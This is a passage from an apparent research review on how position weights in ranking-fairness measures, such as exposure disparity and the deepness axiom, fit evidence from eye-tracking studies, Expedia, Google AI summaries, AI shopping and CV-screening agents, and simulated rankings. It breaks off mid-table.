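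Reversing the order of the results shows how far down the page readers will go to find something better. The average position of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed one. It would have stayed at 2.66 if students had paid attention only to position, and risen to 8.34 if they had followed the same results to their new places on a page of ten. The actual figure is about a quarter of the way from 2.66 to 8.34.

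Students also looked further down the reversed pages, which a fixed set of position weights can't capture.

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, analysed the same three conditions and found that students strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. The Cornell Daily Sun reported a sample of 22 undergraduates (*Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google*, 2007), so this is probably the same experiment.

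Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski later repeated the experiment with students in Hamburg in 2016, obtaining complete data from 25, and reported it in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. In the normal order, the first result drew up to 80% of first clicks. When the top two results were swapped, the result that had been first drew about 55% of first clicks from second place.

In the reversed order, the students looked at all ten results fairly evenly, with small peaks at the top and the bottom. About half of them clicked the last result, which Google had ranked first. They spent 37.6 seconds on the page, compared with 16.5 in the normal order. Position affected where they looked more than relevance did, but relevance had a much stronger effect on what they clicked.

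This suggests that a careful reader can largely undo a bad ranking. But most of these participants studied library science or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at searching. By contrast, *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* reports that when the researchers placed the right answer low on the page, people took longer and found it less often, partly because they rarely looked that far down.

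### Ads, carousels and AI answers

All these experiments used a plain list, which is less cluttered than a real page, and two of the teams removed the advertisements to keep it plain.

*AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) adds the position of every item on the page to a dataset of 2,776 searches in which people looked at real Google pages with commercial content. The saved pages date from 2022 and 2023. Among ordinary results alone, the first has the highest click rate, at 37.4%. Among all items in the main column, including ads, the top slot has a click rate of 18.5% and the second slot has 23.3%.

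The reason is that the top slot often holds a row of ads. People looked at 99.7% of these rows, but only 10% of clicks in the main column went to them. They looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes and clicked on only two in the whole dataset. Nobody randomised what appeared where, so these figures are not evidence that second place is better than first for the same item. But they show that a result's rank among the results may differ from its place on the page, and that being seen can bring very few clicks.

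Streaming services such as Netflix show films in carousels, which are rows that viewers scroll sideways. *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, 2025) presented the first eye-tracking dataset for this layout and reported the familiar F-shaped pattern, with attention concentrated at the top left. *Riding the Carousel* (2025) describes the main task, in which 87 people each chose a film from 30 desktop screens.

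*Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) reanalysed 2,375 of these screens and revised the original interpretation. Attention falls from the top row to the bottom, but it does not follow the F-pattern when people swipe sideways. The vertical finding is less confounded by popularity, because the researchers put the rows in random order but sorted the films within each row by popularity.

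The carousel study also tested the examination hypothesis, which many click models use. According to this hypothesis, the chance of a click is the chance that the reader looks at an item times the chance that she clicks on it after looking, and position affects only the first of these. In the carousel data, the chance of a click after a look also varied with position. The earlier finding that students trusted Google's first result also contradicts the hypothesis. Position weights based only on eye movements will therefore miss part of the value of a good position.

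Attention patterns vary even more in grids. In their review of earlier work, Kang and colleagues describe regular grids where attention concentrates at the top left, a grid with a second, smaller cluster of clicks at the bottom right, and an image search page where people favoured the middle. On the image search page, an item could lose attention by moving up to the top row.

Since 2024, Google has also shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) says they appear above every other result, although ads are sometimes higher. Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries do not appear among the first-page results. A measure of the ranked list doesn't count the exposure these sites get from the summaries, which also push the top result in the list down the page. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026)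 tracks how a panel of 900 Americans browsed such pages, but browsing records don't show where people looked.

### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

The students in the Cornell experiments had little at stake. They got extra course credit, and a wrong answer about the tallest mountain in New York had no consequences for them. A bad hire affects an employer for years, so she might read more of the list than the students did, or less if she has a hundred other applications to read that morning.

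Most of the questions in the Hamburg experiment also had a right answer, so students could recognise the page they wanted and knew when to stop. Employers have no such signal. If several applicants would do, an employer may stop at the first good one and never learn that the seventh was just as good. Position would then matter more in hiring than it did in the experiment.

A session with ten questions is too short for participants to form habits. A recruiter who uses the same system every day learns whether its top suggestions are any good, and may come to trust or ignore them. Schultheiß and colleagues also point out that an experimenter was in the room and that participants could not type their own queries.

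The main limitation of these experiments is that the lists were short. Most had ten results, while a job posting can draw hundreds of applications. We cannot tell from these data whether attention falls by less between 40th and 41st place than between 20th and 21st. The breaks at the edge of the screen and the end of the page suggest that in a long list, layout may matter as much as position. On a phone, which shows fewer results at a time, the first break would presumably come sooner.

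### AI models as readers

The reader of a ranked list is increasingly a program. A company may ask a large language model to choose among CVs, or a shopper may let an AI agent pick a product. Experiments on these readers are easier to run than experiments on people, because researchers can give a program the same list in thousands of different orders.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products in each of eight categories. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges such as "Sponsored", and asked three models to buy one item. The shop was shown as a web page in one version and as a plain list of product data in another. The researchers then estimated how much each position affected a product's chance of being bought.

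We can use their estimates for the plain list to calculate how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. The last column shows each position's share of the total logarithmic weight.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logarithmic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 27.4% | 16.5% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
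| 3 | 15.7% | 12.7% | 21.9% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 12.8% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 8.0% | 11.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| 7 | 5.2% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 4.1% | 9.3% | 11.1% | 8.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 comes close to the logarithmic weights, closer than the students did. GPT-4.1 strongly favours first place and shows no clear trend after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash favours third place. The Gemini figures are less certain because they come from 800 choices, compared with 4,000 for each of the others, but the gap between third and fourth place is too large to be due to chance.

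The web page showed two rows of four products. All three models favoured the top row, but they did not all favour the same columns. If the products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the two middle columns, would choose it only 11% of the time.

These preferences can change between versions of the same model. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. All three models date from 2025, so their curves may already be obsolete. It will probably remain true that each model has its own curve, which has to be measured again after each update.

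Telling the models to ignore position made only a modest difference. Also saying that the buyer was price-sensitive had a larger effect, and GPT-4.1's preference for first place in the plain list nearly disappeared. As in the human results, position seems to matter less when the reader knows exactly what she is looking for.

Models that read CVs are also sensitive to order. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. When a model compared two CVs, their order significantly changed which one it chose. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested all six orders of three candidates. The researchers had designed the task so that a particular candidate should win half the time, but GPT-4 often chose that candidate almost always or almost never, depending on the order.

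Some of this may be due to labels. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, Du and Liu (2026) distinguish position bias, a preference for certain places in the list, from token bias, a preference for certain labels, such as "A" over "B". An experiment that always labels the first candidate "1" can't separate the two. In the plain-list version of the shopping experiment, the models answered with a product number, so GPT-4.1's preference for first place might partly be a preference for the number 1.

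Du and Liu also review work showing that models given several long documents sometimes overlook those in the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect gives a U-shaped curve, with the best positions at the two ends. Other studies they review found that models recommending products favoured items early in the list and neglected those at the end. Position effects in AI readers can therefore be top-heavy, U-shaped or irregular, depending on the model and the task.

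### Documents that a model reads before it answers

The same issue arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* that NDCG and similar scores suit RAG poorly because they are based on a person whose attention falls while reading down the list, whereas a model processes all the documents together. Their proposed score uses a position discount designed for models and also counts the harm from documents that are related to the question but misleading, which a person might skip.

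Fairness researchers have mostly kept the idea of exposure. *Towards Fair RAG* (2024) compares each document's expected exposure with a target. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) describes a method that tracks each demographic group's position-weighted exposure and corrects imbalances as it selects documents. The balance between groups in the generated text closely followed the balance in exposure across all the ranking methods tested.

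That is encouraging for exposure measures, but it doesn't show the position weights were right. A group with few documents near the top often has few documents overall, so a simple count of each group's documents might have predicted the text just as well. Testing the weights would require keeping the same documents and changing only their order.

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that documents at different positions influence the output differently. It adds that documents in RAG usually matter for fairness because they can bias the answer, not because they deserve fair treatment themselves. A position's weight should therefore match its influence on the answer, whether or not that influence decreases further down the list.

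### When the curve does not fall

Suppose an AI agent chooses from eight identical products listed in the order A B A B A B A B, where A and B are two groups of sellers. Each A is directly above a B, so swapping any of these four pairs would lift a B by one place. The table shows how many percentage points of the agent's choices each swap would move to group B, according to the estimates for the plain list.

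| Swap | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logarithmic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2 | 14.3 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Positions 3 and 4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| Positions 5 and 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Positions 7 and 8 | 1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

On this list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 show the pattern that deepness requires, and the top swap matters even more than the logarithmic weights imply. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, swapping third and fourth place matters almost seven times as much as the top swap, so an auditor who used ED with logarithmic weights would look for unfairness in the wrong place.

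Even the first two models violate the axiom on other lists. Claude Sonnet 4 chooses second and third place almost equally often, so swapping them matters less than swapping fourth and fifth. GPT-4.1 chooses fifth place more often than fourth, so a seller who moves up from fifth to fourth loses sales.

A curve that rises anywhere violates both deepness and monotonicity, the more basic requirement that moving a B above an equally relevant A should count in B's favour. For example, a U-shaped curve for five places might have weights of 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Moving a B from fifth to fourth place would then reduce her exposure by 0.4, as much as moving her from first to second. Any measure with falling weights would record the same move from fifth to fourth as a gain.

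Auditors can measure the weights for the model in question and use those in ED, even if the resulting measure fails both properties. The score then still reflects what happens to the sellers. But the weights would have to change with every model update, and a marketplace whose customers use several agents has no single curve.

It may be better to remove the position effect. A company can run the model several times, with the candidates in a different random order each time, and combine the results. Du and Liu describe this method from earlier work. It gives every candidate the same chance of a good position. Alternatively, the model can score each CV separately, so that position can't affect the scores. Roy and colleagues found that such scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. If a recruiter then reads the candidates in order of their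 scores, position affects the recruiter instead of the model.

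## Evidence from search engines, marketplaces and hiring

Live websites record what millions of people click and buy, which is closer to what a seller or an applicant cares about than where a few dozen people look in a laboratory study. But click rates reflect both position and quality, so an auditor who takes position weights directly from them will usually make the weights too steep.

When the travel site Expedia used its normal ranking, people who clicked on a hotel near the top of the list were more likely to book it than people who clicked on one further down. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) found that when Expedia listed hotels in random order, bookings per click were about the same at every position. Part of the apparent advantage of a high position therefore came from Expedia putting the hotels people wanted there.

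### Separating position from quality

Most corrections start from a click model, a formula for the chance of a click. *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the common one based on the examination hypothesis. It multiplies the chance that the reader looks at an item (the position weight) by the chance that she clicks on it after looking (its relevance). Click records contain only the product, so we need another way to find one of the factors.

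The most direct way to measure how position affects clicks is to shuffle the items. Average relevance is then the same at every position, so any difference in click rates comes from position alone. If first place gets a click in 10% of searches and third place in 4%, third place has a weight of 0.4 relative to first. A natural swap gives the same information on a smaller scale. We find an item that is sometimes first and sometimes third for reasons unrelated to its quality, and compare its click rates in the two places.

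Once we know the weights, we can divide the clicks at each position by that position's weight. Suppose a shop shows three lamps in the same order in 1,000 searches, and no shopper clicks more than once. Suppose also that an earlier experiment with shuffled lists gave the three positions weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Position | Clicks | Weight from shuffling | Clicks per look | Shoppers who look (cascade model) | Clicks per look (cascade model) |
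|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 120 | 0.6 | 20% | 800 | 15% |
| 3 | 90 | 0.4 | 22.5% | 680 | 13.2% |

The first lamp gets more than twice as many clicks as the third, but after correcting for position, the third is slightly more attractive. With logarithmic weights, the lamps' estimated attractiveness would be 20%, 19% and 18%, making the third the least attractive. An error in the weights affects a fairness audit twice, because the auditor uses them to estimate both how much exposure each group gets and how much its relevance warrants.

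The last two columns use the cascade model, which Craswell and colleagues proposed in 2008. In this model, a shopper starts at the top, decides whether to click on each item before looking at the next, and stops at her first click. All 1,000 shoppers see the first lamp, the 800 who didn't click on it see the second, and so on.

In this model, the weight drop after position k is the share of readers who click at position k, so deepness only requires click rates to fall from each position to the next, which they usually do. Under the examination hypothesis, falling click rates in a shuffled list show only that higher positions are better. For deepness, each fall would also have to be smaller than the one before. The choice of click model can therefore largely decide whether the axiom holds, before anyone looks at the size of the drops.

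If every item has the same chance r of getting a click from a reader who looks at it, the cascade weights are geometric with p = 1 − r. For example, if one look in five leads to a click, we get the curve with p = 0.8. But the original cascade model doesn't account for people who click twice or give up without clicking, and the examination hypothesis leaves out the effect of items higher on the list.

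Dividing by a small weight also makes the estimates erratic. An item shown for 100 searches in a position with a weight of 0.01 is expected to get one look, so a single click gives it an estimated relevance of 100%. Li and colleagues add one imaginary look and credit it with the query's average click rate. If that average is 20%, the estimate falls to (1 + 0.2)/(1 + 1), or 60%.

Correcting click data doesn't help items that nobody ever sees. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) argue in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* that relevance scores from clicks are therefore a poor measure of who deserves exposure. Many items have no reliable score, and the others may not have scores that support statements such as "twice as relevant", which proportional fairness needs. They also ask whose benefit the score should reflect, since a job seeker gains from attention from employers likely to hire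 her, while an employer gains from seeing people who will stay.

### Hotels in random order

The Expedia data cover 166,036 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia listed the hotels in random order. Ursu estimated how much more often people clicked on hotels in the first 20 places than on those lower down:

| Positions | Extra chance of a click (percentage points) | Extra chance of a booking after a click (percentage points) |
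|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| 6–10 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| 11–15 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 16–20 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

None of the booking figures differs significantly from zero. The click advantage falls by 3.5 points from the first block to the second, then by 1.3 and 0.6 points over the next two steps. The drops get smaller further down the ranking, as deepness requires.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click. This doesn't distort the shape of the click curve, because leaving out the other searches raises the click rate at every position by the same factor. Expedia also oversampled searches that ended in a booking, which matters little as long as bookings per click don't depend on position.

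Grouping positions into blocks of five hides differences among the first few. Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2026) uses the same random lists to estimate separate drops for those positions. The figures below follow the formula in the paper's appendix, although the text there numbers the steps differently.

| Step down | Fall in clicks (percentage points) | Fall in bookings (percentage points) |
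|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 2.40 | −0.01 |
| 2nd to 3rd | 1.27 | 0.08 |
| 3rd to 4th | 1.74 | 0.15 |
| Each later step | 0.09 | 0.006 |

The click figures are consistent with deepness in the top places. The drop from third to fourth place is larger than the drop from second to third, but the axiom doesn't compare neighbouring drops. The drop from first to second place is only 1.4 times the drop from third to fourth, and the Cornell eye-tracking data gave a similar ratio of 1.2. With logarithmic weights, the ratio is 5.3. The figures cannot test the axiom after fourth place, because the estimate assumes equal steps there.

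The large drop after third place may occur because lower-ranked hotels were off the screen at first. People saw up to three hotels before they had to scroll, depending on screen size, according to *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022).

The booking figures support the deepness axiom less well. Moving from fourth to third place detectably increased bookings, but moving from second to first did not. If bookings per click were constant, the move from second to first should have added about 0.16 points. Perhaps some people click on the first hotel because of its position and then book another. However, only about 8% of these searches ended in a booking, and the estimate for the move from second to first has a margin of error of about 0.1 points either way, so I wouldn't reject deepness for bookings on this evidence.

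In most Expedia searches, positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 held an "opaque offer", an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount. The offer pushed the hotels below it down one place without changing their order. Ursu found that people clicked less on a hotel when an offer had pushed it down, and concluded that position matters because looking further takes effort, not because people expect higher hotels to be better. This conclusion assumes that any such expectation would depend on a hotel's order among the hotels, not its place on the page.

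This differs from the laboratory searches, where students seemed to trust Google's first result. Each explanation could be right for different sites. People may have less reason to trust a travel site's ranking than Google's, or may have stronger views about hotels than about web pages.

Ursu estimates the average position effect at $2.64, whereas estimates from earlier work on hotel searches without randomised lists were as high as $35. The studies used different data and models, so we can't attribute the whole difference to randomisation, but it is a reason to be cautious about statistical corrections that rely on ordinary rankings.

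The effect of position also depends on the hotel. In Greminger's earlier paper, moving down one place lowered the click rate of an unattractive hotel (at the 10th percentile) by about 0.08 percentage points. The drop was twice as large for a typical hotel and more than three times as large for an attractive one (at the 90th percentile). The examination hypothesis predicts this, because a swap changes an item's clicks by the difference in position weight times the item's relevance. This is also a practical reason for the axiom to require that the two swaps involve equally relevant candidates.

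Search advertising seems to show the opposite pattern. Greminger notes that studies of search ads found weaker position effects for ads with high click rates, perhaps because people who search for a particular company will find its link wherever it is.

### Search results below an AI summary

The AI summaries that Google shows above many search results change how much a high position is worth. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* reports that they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

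That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the summaries, because Google shows them only for some questions, and someone who asks for a simple fact might not have clicked anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this problem with a browser extension that removed the summaries for a random group of users. Their experiment ran in January and February 2026 with 1,065 Americans, including a third group that used Google's chatbot-style AI Mode.

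Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search when they saw the summary and 0.61 times when a browser extension had removed it. They made no such click in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. PPC Land reports that in a revised version of the study from June 2026, the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8%.

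Almost all of the effect came from searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page. The next table shows clicks per search for each ordinary result in those searches.

| Position | Without summary | With summary | Without summary, relative to first | Logarithmic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
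| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Clicks fall much faster with rank than the logarithmic weights do, and each of the first few drops is smaller than the one before. But nobody randomised the order of the results, so part of the decline occurs because Google succeeds in putting the best page first.

We can't tell from these clicks alone how much attention second place gets. If all the results were equally relevant, second place would get 39% as much as first. Under the cascade model it would get 77%, because only 23% of readers stop at the first result. The Cornell students' figure for second place was also 77%. Under the cascade model, 58% of readers would still be looking at sixth place, compared with 14% in the Cornell data, probably because the model leaves out people who give up.

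Google's summary cuts the gap in clicks between first and second place from 0.14 to 0.08 per search. ED with fixed weights gives the same score with or without the summary. It would also miss a disparity between groups of publishers whose pages rank equally high, if one group mostly answers questions for which Google shows a summary.

The remaining clicks don't seem to be worth more. Agarwal and Sen report in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that people who clicked after seeing a summary stayed on the website about as long as people who clicked without seeing one.

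On 1 December 2026, Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says half of the sites regularly shown in those features have a higher click rate there than in search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data*, Wilson-Beales (2026) found that this wasn't true of most sites he checked, although he warns that they aren't a fair sample. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a ten-site check in which the click rate in AI features was less than half that of ordinary web search. Wilson-Beales also found that appearances in AI search features rose for every site while click rates fell for most, so a site can gain exposure without gaining many readers.

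### Testing the axiom on recruiters

Comparable evidence from hiring is scarce. Recruitment sites could collect it, since they can log which profiles an employer opens. But in ordinary logs, the candidate in first place is usually also the one the system scored highest, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of the candidate's qualifications.

A recruitment site could randomise the order of neighbouring applicants with almost equal scores. This would barely affect the quality of the ranking for employers, because swapping two neighbours whose relevance differs by 0.01 lowers DCG by less than 0.004, even at the top of the list. The site could also use the swaps to measure directly how much the weight drops from each position to the next, which is what the axiom describes.

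Testing deepness requires many lists. Suppose employers open the fifth profile on 5% of lists and the sixth on 4.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 29,000 lists, by a standard calculation. Testing deepness would take more, because it means comparing that drop with another. The InfoJobs data cover 8,429 job offers, so even a large national site might need several years of data unless it combined neighbouring positions.

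### From attention to income

ED treats exposure as the benefit, although a seller wants sales and an applicant wants a job. Li and colleagues propose measuring income instead, defined broadly to include orders and other benefits. An item's income is its exposure times a "unit income" that depends on the circumstances. For example, a restaurant gains more from a high ranking at lunchtime than in mid-afternoon.

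Suppose a unit of exposure is worth 1 at lunchtime and 0.2 in the afternoon. Two equally good restaurants alternate in first place, with A always first at lunchtime and B always first in the afternoon. With logarithmic weights of 1 for first place and 0.631 for second, both have an average exposure of 0.815. A's income is 1 + 0.2 × 0.631 = 1.126, while B's is 0.631 + 0.2 = 0.831, so A earns about 36% more from a rotation that looks fair when judged by average exposure.

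The paper's subtitle mentions "non-linear" income functions, but in its model income at any one moment is proportional to exposure, at a rate that can vary between sellers and over time. Deepness therefore still makes sense within a single list if the two swaps involve sellers with the same unit income, but it doesn't apply to swaps at different times. In the restaurant example, swapping second and third place at lunchtime moves 0.131 of income, while swapping first and second in the afternoon moves 0.074.

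Li and colleagues took income patterns from real advertising and shopping records, but they assigned these patterns arbitrarily to documents from search benchmarks and assumed logarithmic attention. So their results concern how to share income once the rates are known, not how income depends on position. The Expedia data come closer to showing this dependence. Bookings were roughly proportional to clicks across blocks of five positions, though perhaps not within the first few positions.

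A non-linear relationship between exposure and benefit could break the axiom. If craftspeople could each handle only as much work as an exposure of 0.5 brings in, the first three places would be equally valuable under logarithmic weights, and the first swap that matters would be between third and fourth place. Milder diminishing returns would only reduce the extra importance of swaps near the top. If the benefit were the square root of exposure, swapping first and second place would matter 8 times as much as swapping fifth and sixth, instead of 12 times.

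### When readers treat groups differently

Equal exposure also fails to produce equal outcomes if readers are prejudiced. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, add a factor for the candidate's group to the click model:

chance of a click = (position weight) × (group factor) × (relevance)

The factor is 1 for one group and less than 1 for the group that readers underestimate. The paper doesn't measure it on real employers, but it cites several user studies in which group membership affected people's judgments. In one, people rated career search results higher when they matched stereotypes. In another, Sühr and colleagues found that employers' persistent gender preferences can limit what a fair ranking algorithm achieves.

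Suppose A and B are equally qualified, but employers who look at B's profile are 20% less likely to click on it. If the two take turns in first place, B gets 20% fewer clicks than A. With logarithmic weights, B would have to be first about three-quarters of the time to get as many clicks as A. Whether a ranking should make up for employers' prejudice in this way is a moral and legal question, and using ED means assuming that equal exposure is enough.

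The problem grows when the system learns from clicks, because it treats the missing clicks as evidence that B is less relevant and gives B less exposure. A fairness measure based on the same relevance scores then rates the result as fair. Vardasbi and colleagues calculate the damage in a simplified case with evenly spread scores. If the group factor is 0.8, three-quarters of the affected group's relevant candidates are guaranteed to stay above all the irrelevant ones. If it is 0.6, only a third are, and at 0.5 none are.

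Their remedy is to estimate the group factor and divide by it, as with the position weight. This assumes that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups across many queries combined, though the groups can differ on a particular query. If true relevance does differ overall, the correction treats that difference as prejudice too. The method also makes sense only where people share some standard of merit, so it would suit job applicants but not people looking for a roommate.

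Deepness still holds if the group factor is the same at every position, because the factor then multiplies the effect of all matching swaps equally and the higher swap still matters more. The fair value does change, because an ED of zero no longer means equal clicks. Deepness could fail if prejudice varied with position, for instance if recruiters accepted the system's first choices but relied on their own instincts further down.

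### Shortlists, full reviews and lists of suspects

In some settings, the top of the list has no special value, or a high position does harm. The table gives weights that would fit six uses of a list of 20, with negative weights for harm. The two middle columns show how much weight each swap moves, ignoring the sign.

| Use of the list | Position weight | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 10 and 11 | Require deepness? |
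|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer reads down and may stop at any point | 0.8^(k − 1) | 0.200 | 0.027 | yes |
| An employer interviews the first ten | 1 for the first ten, then 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| A panel reads every application with equal care | 1 everywhere | 0 | 0 | no |
| An office deals with every case in order | 1 − (k − 1)/20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | no |
| Inspectors investigate the first ten | −1 for the first ten, then 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
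| A newspaper prints a list of the worst offenders | −0.8^(k − 1) | 0.200 | 0.027 | yes |

When an employer interviews everyone on a shortlist, getting an interview depends only on being on the list. The four-fifths rule in American employment law treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose 40 women and 60 men apply, and three women and seven men get the ten interviews. The selection rates are 7.5% for women and 11.7% for men, a ratio of 0.64. If the woman in eleventh place swaps places with the man in tenth, both rates become 10%.

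Yashwant and colleagues audited a system that matches candidates to jobs. They added signs of characteristics such as gender, age or disability to otherwise identical CVs and ranked them for five jobs. The share of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist stayed within the audit's limits for all nine variants, while the average change in rank was borderline. The shortlist result matters much more than the changes in rank if the employer interviews everyone on the shortlist, but the changes in rank also matter if the employer calls people in order until someone accepts.

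Often nobody knows in advance how many people the employer will interview. The right weight for position k is then the chance that the interviews reach k, and the drop in weight from k to the next position is the chance that they end at k. If the employer is equally likely to interview any number from 5 to 15, the weight is 1 for the first five places and then falls in equal steps to zero at sixteenth place. These weights still fail the deepness axiom, which would fit an employer who most often interviews only one person.

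If a panel reads every application with equal care, the order gives nobody more attention. ED with uniform weights is always zero, so an auditor should look for unfairness in the panel's decisions. The order might still affect those decisions, for example if the panel gets tired or compares each application with the one before. Randomizing the order would prevent this effect from systematically harming one group and let the auditor measure it.

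Even when an office deals with every case, people may care how long they wait. If each case takes about the same time, moving up one place saves the same time anywhere in the queue. Linear weights then fit exactly, and ED becomes a multiple of PSP. This is probably the best argument for PSP as a measure of real harm, since it treats all swaps equally and here that matches what people lose. If long waits do disproportionate damage, as they might for patients who are getting worse, swaps near the bottom should count for more, which is the reverse of deepness.

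In a list of suspects, a high place is a disadvantage, so the auditor must reverse the sign of the weights. Monotonicity must also be reversed, but deepness is unaffected because it concerns only the size of a change. How the weights change with position depends on what investigators do with the list. If a tax office has enough staff for 200 audits, there is a threshold after position 200, whereas in a published list of offenders, whoever is at the top may bear most of the shame.

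Weighting swaps by position is harder to justify for criminal risk scores such as COMPAS. Researchers often turn these scores into rankings, but a judge normally sees one defendant's score, not their rank. Because there are only ten possible scores, a defendant may move up hundreds of places without a change in score, or move up one place and enter a higher risk category. The weight of a swap should therefore depend on how judges respond to each score, which rank-based measures don't capture, even if they satisfy deepness.

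## Tests of fairness measures on simulated and benchmark rankings

The order B A A A B B gives group B first place and the last two places. Whether B comes out ahead depends on the position weights:

| Weights | ED | Group with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, in steps of 0.1 | −0.100 | A |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | −0.072 | A |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | +0.073 | B |
| Logarithmic | +0.060 | B |
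| Reciprocal | +0.094 | B |

The last four curves all satisfy deepness, but they give different answers about which group is worse off. With geometric weights, the answer changes when p crosses about 0.62. So an auditor who accepts deepness still has to choose a curve, and that choice can change the result.

We built this list to make the point, and such lists might be rare in practice. Several studies have compared fairness measures on simulated rankings or on benchmarks, which are shared datasets for testing many systems on the same task.

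### Rankings with a known bias

In *Measuring Group Advantage*, Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) generated random rankings in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the candidates. One parameter controlled the group's advantage, from 0 (every member last) to 1 (every member first). They averaged ten runs at each setting and compared six measures: rND, rRD, rKL, the absolute value of PSP, a version of the exposure gap with reciprocal weights, and skew (the logarithm of the ratio of the group's share of the top k to its share of the whole list).

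Four of the six measures (rND, rKL, the exposure gap and PSP) rose and fell together and were lowest at the same level of advantage. Kuhlman and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising one of these measures minimises the others. These results seem to suggest that the choice of weights hardly matters.

But the assumptions already rule out the kind of disagreement in the table above. They require the chance of finding a B to change in one direction only, so that it either never rises or never falls from one position to the next. Let q(k) be the chance that position k holds a B, and let q̄ be the average of these chances over the n positions. The expected ED is then

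n/(|A| × |B|) × [b(1)·(q(1) − q̄) + … + b(n)·(q(n) − q̄)]

If q(k) decreases down the list, the positive terms come first and get the larger weights, so the sum is positive for any decreasing weights, whether linear, logarithmic or geometric. Two sets of decreasing weights can give opposite directions of bias only if the bias itself changes direction down the list, as in B A A A B B.

Kuhlman and colleagues checked how often real rankings meet the assumption. They used the top-ten quarterback rankings that about 90 American football experts published in each of 15 weeks, and treated the league's two conferences as the groups. The data were compatible with a steady bias in ten of the weeks but not in the other five, so the theorem doesn't cover a third of this small sample. A week could also pass the test because it had too little data to reveal a departure from the assumption.

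The measures differed in how much unfairness they showed. When a 20% minority filled all the last places, PSP gave the worst possible score, while rND, rKL and the exposure gap gave only about 0.5 out of 1. Schumacher and colleagues later found the same weakness in their own synthetic tests. Kuhlman and colleagues, based on their own results, recommend any of the four measures for training a system to remove bias, but PSP for reporting how much bias there is, especially against a minority.

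### The same lists under different attention curves

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, varied the parameter p of geometric weights to see whether any plausible value would bring a group's share of attention close to its share of the list. If one did, they asked whether real readers behave as that value implies. They rejected logarithmic weights because these fall too slowly and have no parameter to adjust for different sites.

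The clearest reversals came from Google results for political searches. Each website had a score from −1 (only Democratic voters shared its pages) to +1 (only Republican voters did).

| Search | First result | Verdict if attention is spread out | Verdict if attention is concentrated at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| "financial regulation" | neutral | neutral | neutral |
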